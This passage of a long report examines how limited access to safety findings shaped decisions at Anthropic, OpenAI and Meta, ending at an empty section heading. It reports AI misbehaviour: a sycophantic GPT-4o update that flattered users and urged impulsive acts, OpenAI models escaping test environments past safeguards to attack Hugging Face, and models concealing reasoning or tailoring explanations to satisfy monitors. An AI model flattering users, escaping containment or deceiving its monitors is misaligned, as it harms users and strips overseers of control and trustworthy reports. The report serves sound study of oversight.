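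Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI assistance had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. On that view, Anthropic had not crossed its threshold, so an external review was not compulsory. METR reviewed two sections anyway, publishing its comments on misalignment on 20 October and on automated research on 5 November.

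For the November review, METR read the public and private versions of the report along with other non-public data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. There are at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have removed evidence of faster progress from the public version, in which case the restriction itself misled readers. Or the executives may have seen all the evidence and judged it more conservatively than METR did, in which case the public still received an estimate that METR considered too low. METR's conclusion fits either explanation, and both could be partly true.

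### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's earlier reviews had mostly examined arguments written by Anthropic, but this time METR itself investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's account of its access to Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. It interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers,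 who in METR's view knew more than anyone about measuring the acceleration of AI R&D, met its team frequently and helped collect and analyse data. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain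 about this, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Anthropic's own documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. The difference matters even though it looks small. Mowshowitz points out that somebody who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump, with its Claude Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The restricted scores ruled out that argument as well as making the estimate more precise.

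Anthropic's employees gave a much more dramatic account in informal Slack polls, where users of the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company. It had been just as sceptical of the staff survey in the February report, which suggests that it wasn't simply looking for reasons to be alarmed.

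METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The items that Anthropic withheld from METR could have changed that understanding again. METR's researchers began as well-informed outsiders, so readers of the public report, who have seen much less, have reason to expect their own opinions to be at least as unstable.

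Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. The estimate could be too high, because the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

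### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and for the public version it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, describe its access and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, which many of them did.

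METR tried to make up for the redactions by describing what was missing. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, mentions a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The table and explanations elsewhere in the text covered every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. METR still acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

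Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

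The roadmap argument is a strong reason to keep some details secret. If a particular training method doubles the rate of progress, publishing it could double the rate elsewhere. The argument is a weaker reason to hide how large an effect is, or which obstacles might slow it down, unless those facts also reveal the method. Commercial sensitivity is a separate reason, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public has plenty of information it would like to keep from rivals. Only people who have seen the redacted passages can tell how much Anthropic removed for each reason.

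Anthropic had faced a similar problem with Claude Mythos. It attributed the gains behind that model to human research rather than AI assistance, based on interviews with the people involved. The company acknowledged that these interviews were its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public.

Mowshowitz, one of the critics, wished that Anthropic had redacted less but accepted the redactions if the report could not have been released without them. He also endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to competitors. Wider access does create more places from which information can leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed that they had reached no sensitive information.

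A newer arrangement may let METR publish more. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access roughly comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. These grounds for redaction are narrower than the right to redact any non-public information, but how much narrower will depend on how Anthropic interprets them when METR wants to publish unfavourable findings.

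### A threshold that Anthropic expected to cross

When METR's assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

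The policy's wording allows this, because expecting a doubling counts as much as observing one. Anthropic therefore didn't have to settle whether a doubling had already happened, which the published evidence leaves open. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes figures well below a doubling. Its comparison period may also have been unusually slow, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress without significant AI help. A company with the same evidence as METR could reasonably deny that it had observed a doubling and still expect one soon.

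METR's assessment may have influenced the announcement, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. McCandlish had already promised a company report on the pace of progress and on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's leaders had access to the underlying data whether or not METR published anything.

The announcement affects access because Anthropic must commission an external review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version is significantly redacted. But the policy applies the label "highly capable" to individual models that cross the threshold, while the company based its announcement on what it expects of future models, so it is unclear whether any existing model qualifies. If Anthropic decides that none does, the compulsory review could start later than the announcement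 suggests.

### How much weight the public report could carry

Readers could not see the evidence, so they had to trust the people who had. Many still gave the conclusion considerable weight. Mowshowitz reports that the assessment led many people to expect faster progress, although he thought they should have expected it already. METR's record probably helped, since it had told Anthropic in May that the company's argument was inadequate, and its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. When a reviewer changes her mind after seeing confidential evidence, readers learn something about that evidence even if they can't see it.

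Readers could still dismiss the whole assessment because of the redactions, and so ignore the published index, with its estimate and confidence interval. They could also make the opposite mistake of assuming that the hidden evidence must be stronger than the published evidence, which would be an example of the secrecy effect that Travers and colleagues found. Much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it.

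McCandlish's agreement adds less confirmation than it might seem, because he and METR used the same company's data, much like the experts in Madsen and colleagues' study who shared the same models. A second reviewer with full access, who chose what data to request and did not confer with METR, would be a better check. The public would then have a much better reason to believe the conclusion, though it would learn almost nothing more about Anthropic's methods.

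The main decision-makers, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, could read what they needed, so restricted access can't easily explain any mistake they made about the August report. Restricted access matters more for the employees, investors and lawmakers who might press them to decide differently.

There is no public evidence yet on whether the 200 employees with unredacted reports have changed any decision. The rule had been in force for little more than five weeks when the August report came out. Anthropic has not published any objection from these readers to a redaction, or said that it delayed a release because of such an objection. The readers may have had no objections, or the company may have dealt with them privately. Axios reported in late November that many Anthropic employees thought its strongest internal models were unsafe to release, but did not say whether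 any of them had formed that view from a risk report. Anthropic has promised a third-party review of its compliance with the policy about once a year. The review will check whether the company followed its procedures, but under the policy it will not assess whether those procedures led to better decisions.

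## OpenAI's project secrecy, its board and its employees' warnings

Anthropic has published a rule on how many employees see its risk reports, but most of the public evidence about who knew what at OpenAI comes from press reports, court testimony and one frank post-mortem. Several of the witnesses had fallen out with the company's leaders or now work for its rivals, so their accounts need more scrutiny than a written policy does.

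### Information tenting

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was developing its projects under a system called "tenting", or "information tenting" in Gülen's *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (2025). Only staff admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it with the team, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). A tent works much like a compartment for classified information in government.

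OpenAI's controls were meant to prevent theft, and it tightened them after January 2025, when the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. But OpenAI had already used tenting in 2024 for its o1 model, so DeepSeek's release can only have sped up the practice. Gizmodo concluded from a blog post by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, that the company was more secretive than Apple.

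One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", though OpenAI later began giving people access to only the things they needed. All-or-nothing access is awkward for safety work because a specialist who needs one number from a project, such as the success rate in a red team's write-up, must either join the project or do without the number. A tear-line summary is meant to give the specialist that number without access to the rest of the project.

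No published account shows how tenting affected safety staff. The Financial Times' sources complained that teams found it harder to work together and that development slowed. A red team might have had the same trouble, or OpenAI may have let its safety testers into every tent. Tenting seems to have been meant to protect algorithms and unreleased products, so it would cover a test result mainly when the result revealed one of them. If tenting did hinder safety work, it most likely did so by making it harder for testers in different tents to corroborate each other's findings.

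### What directors knew about safety approvals

In 2022 and 2023, a nonprofit board oversaw OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. A separate body, the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed several new models, including GPT-4. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, says the two companies set up this joint board in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's release. OpenAI's directors therefore depended on others to tell them what the joint board had decided.

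In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. The director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Both claims come from insiders who spoke to the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises Hagey's account.

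More evidence emerged in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, brought in 2024, claiming that the company had betrayed its charitable mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and adds that the head lawyer denied saying this. Although Mowshowitz is a severe critic of Altman, he thought that skipping the review was not a crazy decision and objected instead to the false account of the legal advice.

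That allegation had reached some of the directors in 2023, in a 52-page memo by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had taken it from Murati without asking the lawyer, and that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, by disappearing email, because he feared leaks and thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. His caution is understandable, but it meant that the person best placed to contradict the memo never saw it. Directors who complained of unreliable information were relying on second-hand evidence in a restricted document.

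Toner's complaint went beyond individual models. Marcus's *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* quotes a podcast interview in which she said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it, according to Piedmont Exedra.

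The directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT either. Toner told the podcast that they learned of its November 2022 launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She repeated this under oath and testified that she was used to the board not hearing about things, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, a third former director, recalled that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Murati runs a competitor of OpenAI, but her evidence is harder to dismiss as a grudge because in 2023 she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify removing him.

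Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman told the court he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". OpenAI's main answer to Toner came earlier, from its current board chair, Bret Taylor. He said he was disappointed that she kept revisiting these issues, according to Slashdot, and pointed to a law firm's review of Altman's November 2023 dismissal. The review found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. According to Fortune (2024), it attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, which its published summary did not explain.

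Taylor explained why the board dismissed Altman but did not answer Toner's complaint about what the board could know. Directors can lose faith in a chief executive without believing that any particular product is dangerous. The published summary does not address the story about the three enhancements.

If the former directors are right, they did not know the approvals were missing, so they had nothing to discount. The members of the joint board had the record. Executives made the releases, but the directors could have intervened, and they had only an assurance from the person they were supposed to oversee. A false assurance does the same damage as silence did to the release committee. None of these accounts cites a security rule as the cause. Toner eventually found out about the approvals, so a director who knew what to ask for could probably have obtained the record sooner.

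It is much less clear that better information would have changed a release. The joint board may have rejected the other two enhancements as unsafe, or may not have reached them yet. The launch of ChatGPT is even weaker evidence, since nobody has pointed to a safety finding about it that the directors missed. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, thought that a board should not tolerate a chief executive who skips a safety review and misdescribes the rules, even if the model turns out to be safe. He assumed that the lawyers' version of the GPT-4 Turbo episode was accurate and could not confirm it.

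OpenAI has since given directors more power. In December 2023 they gained the right to overrule Altman on the safety of releases, according to Firstpost's *Who's the boss?* (2023). The following May the board set up a safety and security committee. Transformer noted that Altman sat on it, though he later left. According to The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee can delay those releases. If those briefings are its only source of information, it still depends on the people whose release it might stop, as the directors did in 2022. A right to read test results and question the testers privately would do more to fix the problem Toner described.

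### The testers who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began fully withdrawing the update the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company didn't catch the problem before release.

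Before launching a model, OpenAI ran automated tests of its personality and of skills such as maths and coding. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks".

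The automated tests looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of them named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

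OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on the post-mortem the day it appeared, thought the biggest mistake was giving the metrics more weight than the testers' impressions (Willison, 2025).

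Restricted access explains very little here. OpenAI does not say who made the decision, but whoever did knew that the testers were uneasy and could have asked them more. There was also little for anyone to withhold. The testers had only a feeling, and the decision-makers weighed it against figures that looked precise.

The figures were weaker evidence than they seemed. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model can do well in a test of whether users like it. OpenAI had also trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests used the same kind of ratings, so the tests partly measured whether the training had worked.

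This could turn a warning into reassurance. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of updates are sycophantic, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the sycophantic ones and 20% of the others. Their unease should raise the probability that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 25%. If trial users like 80% of the updates in each group, a good trial result should leave that probability at 25%. But a decision-maker who wrongly thinks that users would like only 20% of sycophantic updates will lower it to about 8%, below the 10% she started with.

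By OpenAI's own account, it discounted a warning it had seen. The case may also have been partly a hidden profile, since a researcher who studied emotional reliance might have recognised what the testers had only sensed. OpenAI has not said whether any of those researchers tried the update, or whether a tent kept them from it.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, let some users try models before launch and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the metrics look good. A tester's unease would then carry some weight in the formal decision. The promise addresses warnings that are overridden because the metrics are good, but it does less for those overridden to meet a deadline.

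### Two emails before the attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security protocols. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, whose platform much of the open-source AI world uses.

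The New York Times revealed the exchange in a story that DT Next republished. The employees spoke without permission, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, so both had reasons to make the company look bad. But the reporters had seen the messages, and OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri did not deny the exchange in the reply the Times quoted. He said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

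The executives received this warning in writing, directly from the people who raised it, months before the attack. No manager had summarised it, nobody had removed the evidence, and the executives knew whom to ask for more. Restricted access therefore can't explain their decision. The reason they gave at the time was the release schedule.

That reply doesn't show how dangerous they thought the gap in monitoring was. They may have accepted the employees' point but judged that a delay would be worse, which would be informed disagreement. Or they may have let the deadline keep them from thinking about the danger at all, which would be discounting. The full emails are not public, so outsiders also can't tell how specific the warning was. Large companies receive many warnings, and newspapers mostly report the ones that came true.

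Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI later introduced new safeguards, but its latest model still got past them and reached the internet. A review then found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected. These failures make it harder to say that executives could have stopped the attack by listening to the employees, but they also suggest that the employees were right about the monitoring. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents, so one can happen without executives ignoring these emails. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, blamed very bad security and sloppy training at OpenAI in particular, though he thought other companies were not much better.

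Other decision-makers may have known less than the executives who received the emails. OpenAI employees told the Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. The Times did not identify the recipients or report whether the board's safety committee heard about the emails. If the committee did not, it had the power to delay a release but did not know about a warning that executives had already answered.

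The Times also reported that other employees had asked questions over several months about monitoring and about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used for day-to-day safety. Employees said the company dismissed these questions or acted too slowly. An outside security firm, Hacktron, met a similar response in July when it reported that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500.

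In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. Its report stalled in OpenAI's official reporting programme until the analyst Patrick Wardle contacted friends at the company and Stuckey directly. They then responded. Pusateri said OpenAI took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised. Wardle's experience suggests that a reporting channel open to everyone can still work much better for people who know the right employee.

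### A disputed reorganisation and new rules

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI spokesperson told the technology news site TNW on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW added the denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

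Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects, such as biological risk and cyberattacks. OpenAI says that these staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

TNW raised the concern that no single team now has the whole picture, and the hidden-profile experiments offer some support for this. Jain could put the parts together, but only if her specialists tell her about them. TNW also acknowledged that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that specialists who work beside the engineers may be heard sooner. But working there may also expose the specialists to deadline pressure.

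In the same month, OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached what the company's rules call a critical threshold. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for success, and began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. TNW pointed out that the sequence of events does not show that these precautions led to the reorganisation, or the reverse.

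According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), automated systems now monitor models' reasoning and tool use. Under one of the new rules, if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, OpenAI halts the process that triggered it. The two employees had to persuade busy executives to slow down, whereas under this rule work stops unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue, so a halt need not depend on anyone's rank or schedule.

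The rule covers alerts from a monitoring system, so it would not have helped employees who complained that the monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. This gives a rough idea of how much computing power serious monitoring might have needed earlier in the year, although the emails may have been requests for something that needed much less.

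After its safeguards later failed, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training for its most advanced models. The following week it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest model, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. By then the company had already suffered a very public attack, so the decision doesn't show that the same warning would have stopped a release in the spring.

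### Unnamed employees at OpenAI and Anthropic

In late November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic questioned whether their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Daily Sabah reported that some also feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

These employees evidently think their leaders give the dangers too little weight. Their fear about profit concerns executives' priorities, and executives could put profit first even after reading every finding. Wider access to the findings would not change that. It might help if the executives had seen only favourable summaries, but Axios' sources did not report that they had.

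The sources also said that some advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning, or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. A safety finding based on such an explanation could mislead everyone who reads it, including the testers who wrote it, and access rules can't solve that problem.

Axios relied on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for one story but a small fraction of the workforces of OpenAI and Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the employees are unnamed and that Axios gave no response from executives to the charge about profit. OpenAI did say it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back a model even to its own disadvantage. Without names or roles, readers can't tell whether a source had tested the models or heard about them from a colleague,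 or how many of the sources formed their views independently.

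## Meta's research on harm to users before and after the 2021 leak

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was unusually open with its staff until 2021, when an employee gave thousands of internal documents to the press. The company, which was called Facebook until that October, then restricted much of what staff could see. This allows a rough before-and-after comparison that isn't yet possible for OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of the evidence comes from lawsuits and whistleblowers, and Meta disputes a good deal of it.

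### Research in the open years

Meta taught new employees to "Be Open", one of its values, and they shared their work on Workplace, an internal version of Facebook. *Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021) describes a new employee in the hardware group who marvelled that he could see detailed plans for unannounced products he wasn't working on. Until about 2016, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, regularly shared sensitive information with all staff, and it rarely leaked. But the company grew from 17,000 employees at the end of 2016 to more than 68,000 five years later.

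Frances Haugen worked in Integrity, the division responsible for making the social network safer, and took the documents with her when she left in 2021. They included research on teenagers. In one study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta's researchers also wrote, more strongly, that "we make body issues worse for one in three teenage girls", according to *2021 Facebook leak*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because a survey answer can't show how those girls would have felt without Instagram. The company published some of the research that September and objected that the press had mischaracterised its purpose and results. Instagram's head of public policy said the company stood by the research itself.

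Project Mercury, a 2020 study, came closer to testing cause and effect. Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to see what happened when people deactivated Facebook. Those who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Lawyers for US school districts described the project in a November 2025 court filing, alleging that Meta called off further work and internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). One staff researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that Meta would resemble tobacco companies that kept what they knew about cigarettes secret.

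Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. In *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, the company adds that the research had nothing to do with teenagers or Instagram, and that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them believed they felt better without it. This objection is serious because people know when they have quit Facebook, so expectation could account for some or all of the improvement. Meta also points out that public deactivation studies often produce similar findings. This only partly helps its case, because a common result is unlikely to be a fluke, even though studies that share a flaw confirm one another only weakly. The lawyers complain that Meta didn't attempt a better follow-up, which might have separated expectation from a real effect.

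Whoever ended Project Mercury had the result and rejected it, although it isn't clear how senior that person was. Haugen's documents suggest that this was common. Fortune (2021) found numerous cases in which researchers and ordinary employees uncovered deep-seated problems that the company then overlooked or ignored. According to CJR, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said that executives had built large research teams because they believed that knowing what was wrong would lead to change, but that those teams ran into the power of the Growth and Policy teams. If he is right, researchers got many findings to people with power but failed to persuade them.

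### Whether to keep studying harm

The Wall Street Journal published its story about Instagram and teenage girls on 14 September 2021. The next day, Zuckerberg emailed his top executives that recent events had made him consider changing the company's approach to research on social issues. The email became public in 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, and Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* quotes it at length. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple didn't seem to study such problems, and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them." He thought Meta deserved praise for its research but journalists were more likely to use it as evidence that the company wasn't doing enough.

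At least two executives argued for continuing the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice-president, called it the responsible thing to do, but suggested limiting it to areas where a problem clearly correlated with the use of Meta's products. That rule would be hard to follow, since the company would often need research to find those correlations. Guy Rosen, who led the integrity work, then set out several options. The mildest was to centralise the teams working on highly sensitive topics, partly to control who could read their material, and the most extreme was to disband them and hire outsiders when necessary.

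The executives recommended centralising. They had considered doing much less research because of a leak, and chose to restrict access to it instead.

### Closed groups and second reviews

In October 2021, the company told employees that it would limit who could see Workplace discussions on subjects such as platform safety and election integrity. It said that leaks reduced the effectiveness, efficiency and morale of the teams involved, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*. A new system called the Integrity Umbrella gave automatic access to the division's staff of just over 6,000 and to people in related departments. Everyone else had to apply and give a reason. Several employees pointed out that the system would not have stopped Haugen, because her job would have given her access.

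Other changes affected researchers within Integrity. Senior leaders, including the communications chief Nick Clegg, asked for reports to go through another review before their authors shared them, even in private groups. Managers told some researchers that more people would have to approve a project before work began. For an internal research summit that November, the company put ten of the 70 talks it had already approved through a second, stricter review. Two talks disappeared from the programme, one about efforts to combat hate speech and bullying and the other about how researchers could cope with bad press.

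Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive, defended the new limits in a post to staff. He argued that employees in such a large company were less likely to come across anything useful by chance, and that people write more freely for a small group that shares their background. He could be right, according to the counting formula from the hidden-profile experiments. If ten people can read a finding and each has a 10% chance of raising it, it comes up 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). If only five can read it but more candid writing doubles each person's chance to 20%, it comes up 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5).

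But the candour helps only in conversations among people with access. A senior engineer replied that the rest of the company already understood little about Integrity's work, and that isolating the discussions would make it harder to build safe products. Matt Perault, a former policy director at Facebook, thought the restrictions were prudent but would make decisions worse.

### Child safety in virtual reality

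Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality division, sells headsets that people use to meet strangers in shared virtual spaces. Meta intended them for people aged 13 and over, but an employee wrote as early as April 2017, "We have a child problem and it's probably time to talk about it". In 2025, two current and two former employees gave Congress thousands of pages of documents and alleged that Meta had suppressed research on the dangers to children. The Washington Post's *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say* (2025) describes the documents and the company's replies.

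In October 2021, Zuckerberg publicly promised that Meta would keep doing research and would not avoid it for fear of what it might find. Six weeks later, company lawyers gave Reality Labs researchers a presentation on reducing the risk of studying sensitive subjects, including children. They suggested doing highly sensitive research under legal privilege. Researchers would copy lawyers on every email about a study, let lawyers review all the findings, and share the findings only with those who needed to know. The lawyers also advised against words such as "illegal" and "not compliant". Meta says there is nothing controversial about lawyers explaining privilege, and that its changes after Haugen's leak were meant to make research accurate and high-quality.

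A second document, from January 2023, affected what researchers might learn by telling them to consider whether survey questions were likely to bring up "negative experiences or safety concerns" that had made people quit a device or game. If so, they might need to reword the questions or flag the study for closer scrutiny. According to one researcher's notes, a lawyer also wanted a contractor to tell participants in a study of age misrepresentation not to share personal stories of harm.

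The whistleblowers describe several specific losses:

- **A study of harm to children.** In 2022, a researcher who specialised in young users proposed assessing the harms they faced in virtual reality. She says a lawyer rejected the idea. Meta replies that its lawyers only advise, and that research leaders decide which studies go ahead.
- **Project Horton.** The same researcher planned an international survey on how to verify users' ages, with a budget of $1 million. Earlier research had found that more than half of teenagers lied about their age on one of Meta's headsets. A lawyer asked for additional review by senior leaders in December 2022, and the company cancelled the project just before the holidays. Her boss cited the budget, while Meta says it was already developing parental controls and a way for users to confirm their age.
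- **An interview in Germany.** In April 2023, a teenage boy told two researchers that adults in virtual reality had repeatedly propositioned his brother, who was under ten. The researchers say their boss ordered them to delete the recording and all written records of the claim. The internal report said only that German parents and teenagers feared grooming by strangers.

Meta neither confirmed nor disputed the German account, but said that privacy law requires companies to delete information about children under 13 if they collected it without a parent's consent. Jason Sattizahn, one of the two researchers, says the mother had consented in writing. Even if Meta is right about the recording, an anonymous sentence noting that one family had reported such an approach would seem to pose a much smaller privacy problem. Without that sentence, readers of the report learned that families were afraid,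 but did not learn that any family had reported a specific reason for that fear.

The researcher who had proposed the harm study got round the restrictions by working with a product operations team that was not subject to them. Together they collected hundreds of public allegations of grooming, bullying and simulated sexual acts in a 59-page document, which they shared with a small group of colleagues.

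Some senior people knew about the children anyway. Kelly Stonelake, a former marketing director who is suing Meta over alleged sex discrimination, says that she and several executives tested the company's main virtual world in October 2022 and could barely hear one another over what sounded like young children. They moved their later meetings to a closed virtual space. Meta was by then building supervised accounts for children aged 10 to 12, and a slide presentation included a warning that regulators might still find that the company was breaking the law because "we know" younger children were on the platform. Meta had started this work within months of a legal demand from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, and about five years after the employee's post, which suggests that the demand did more to prompt it than the internal warnings did.

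### What the courts established

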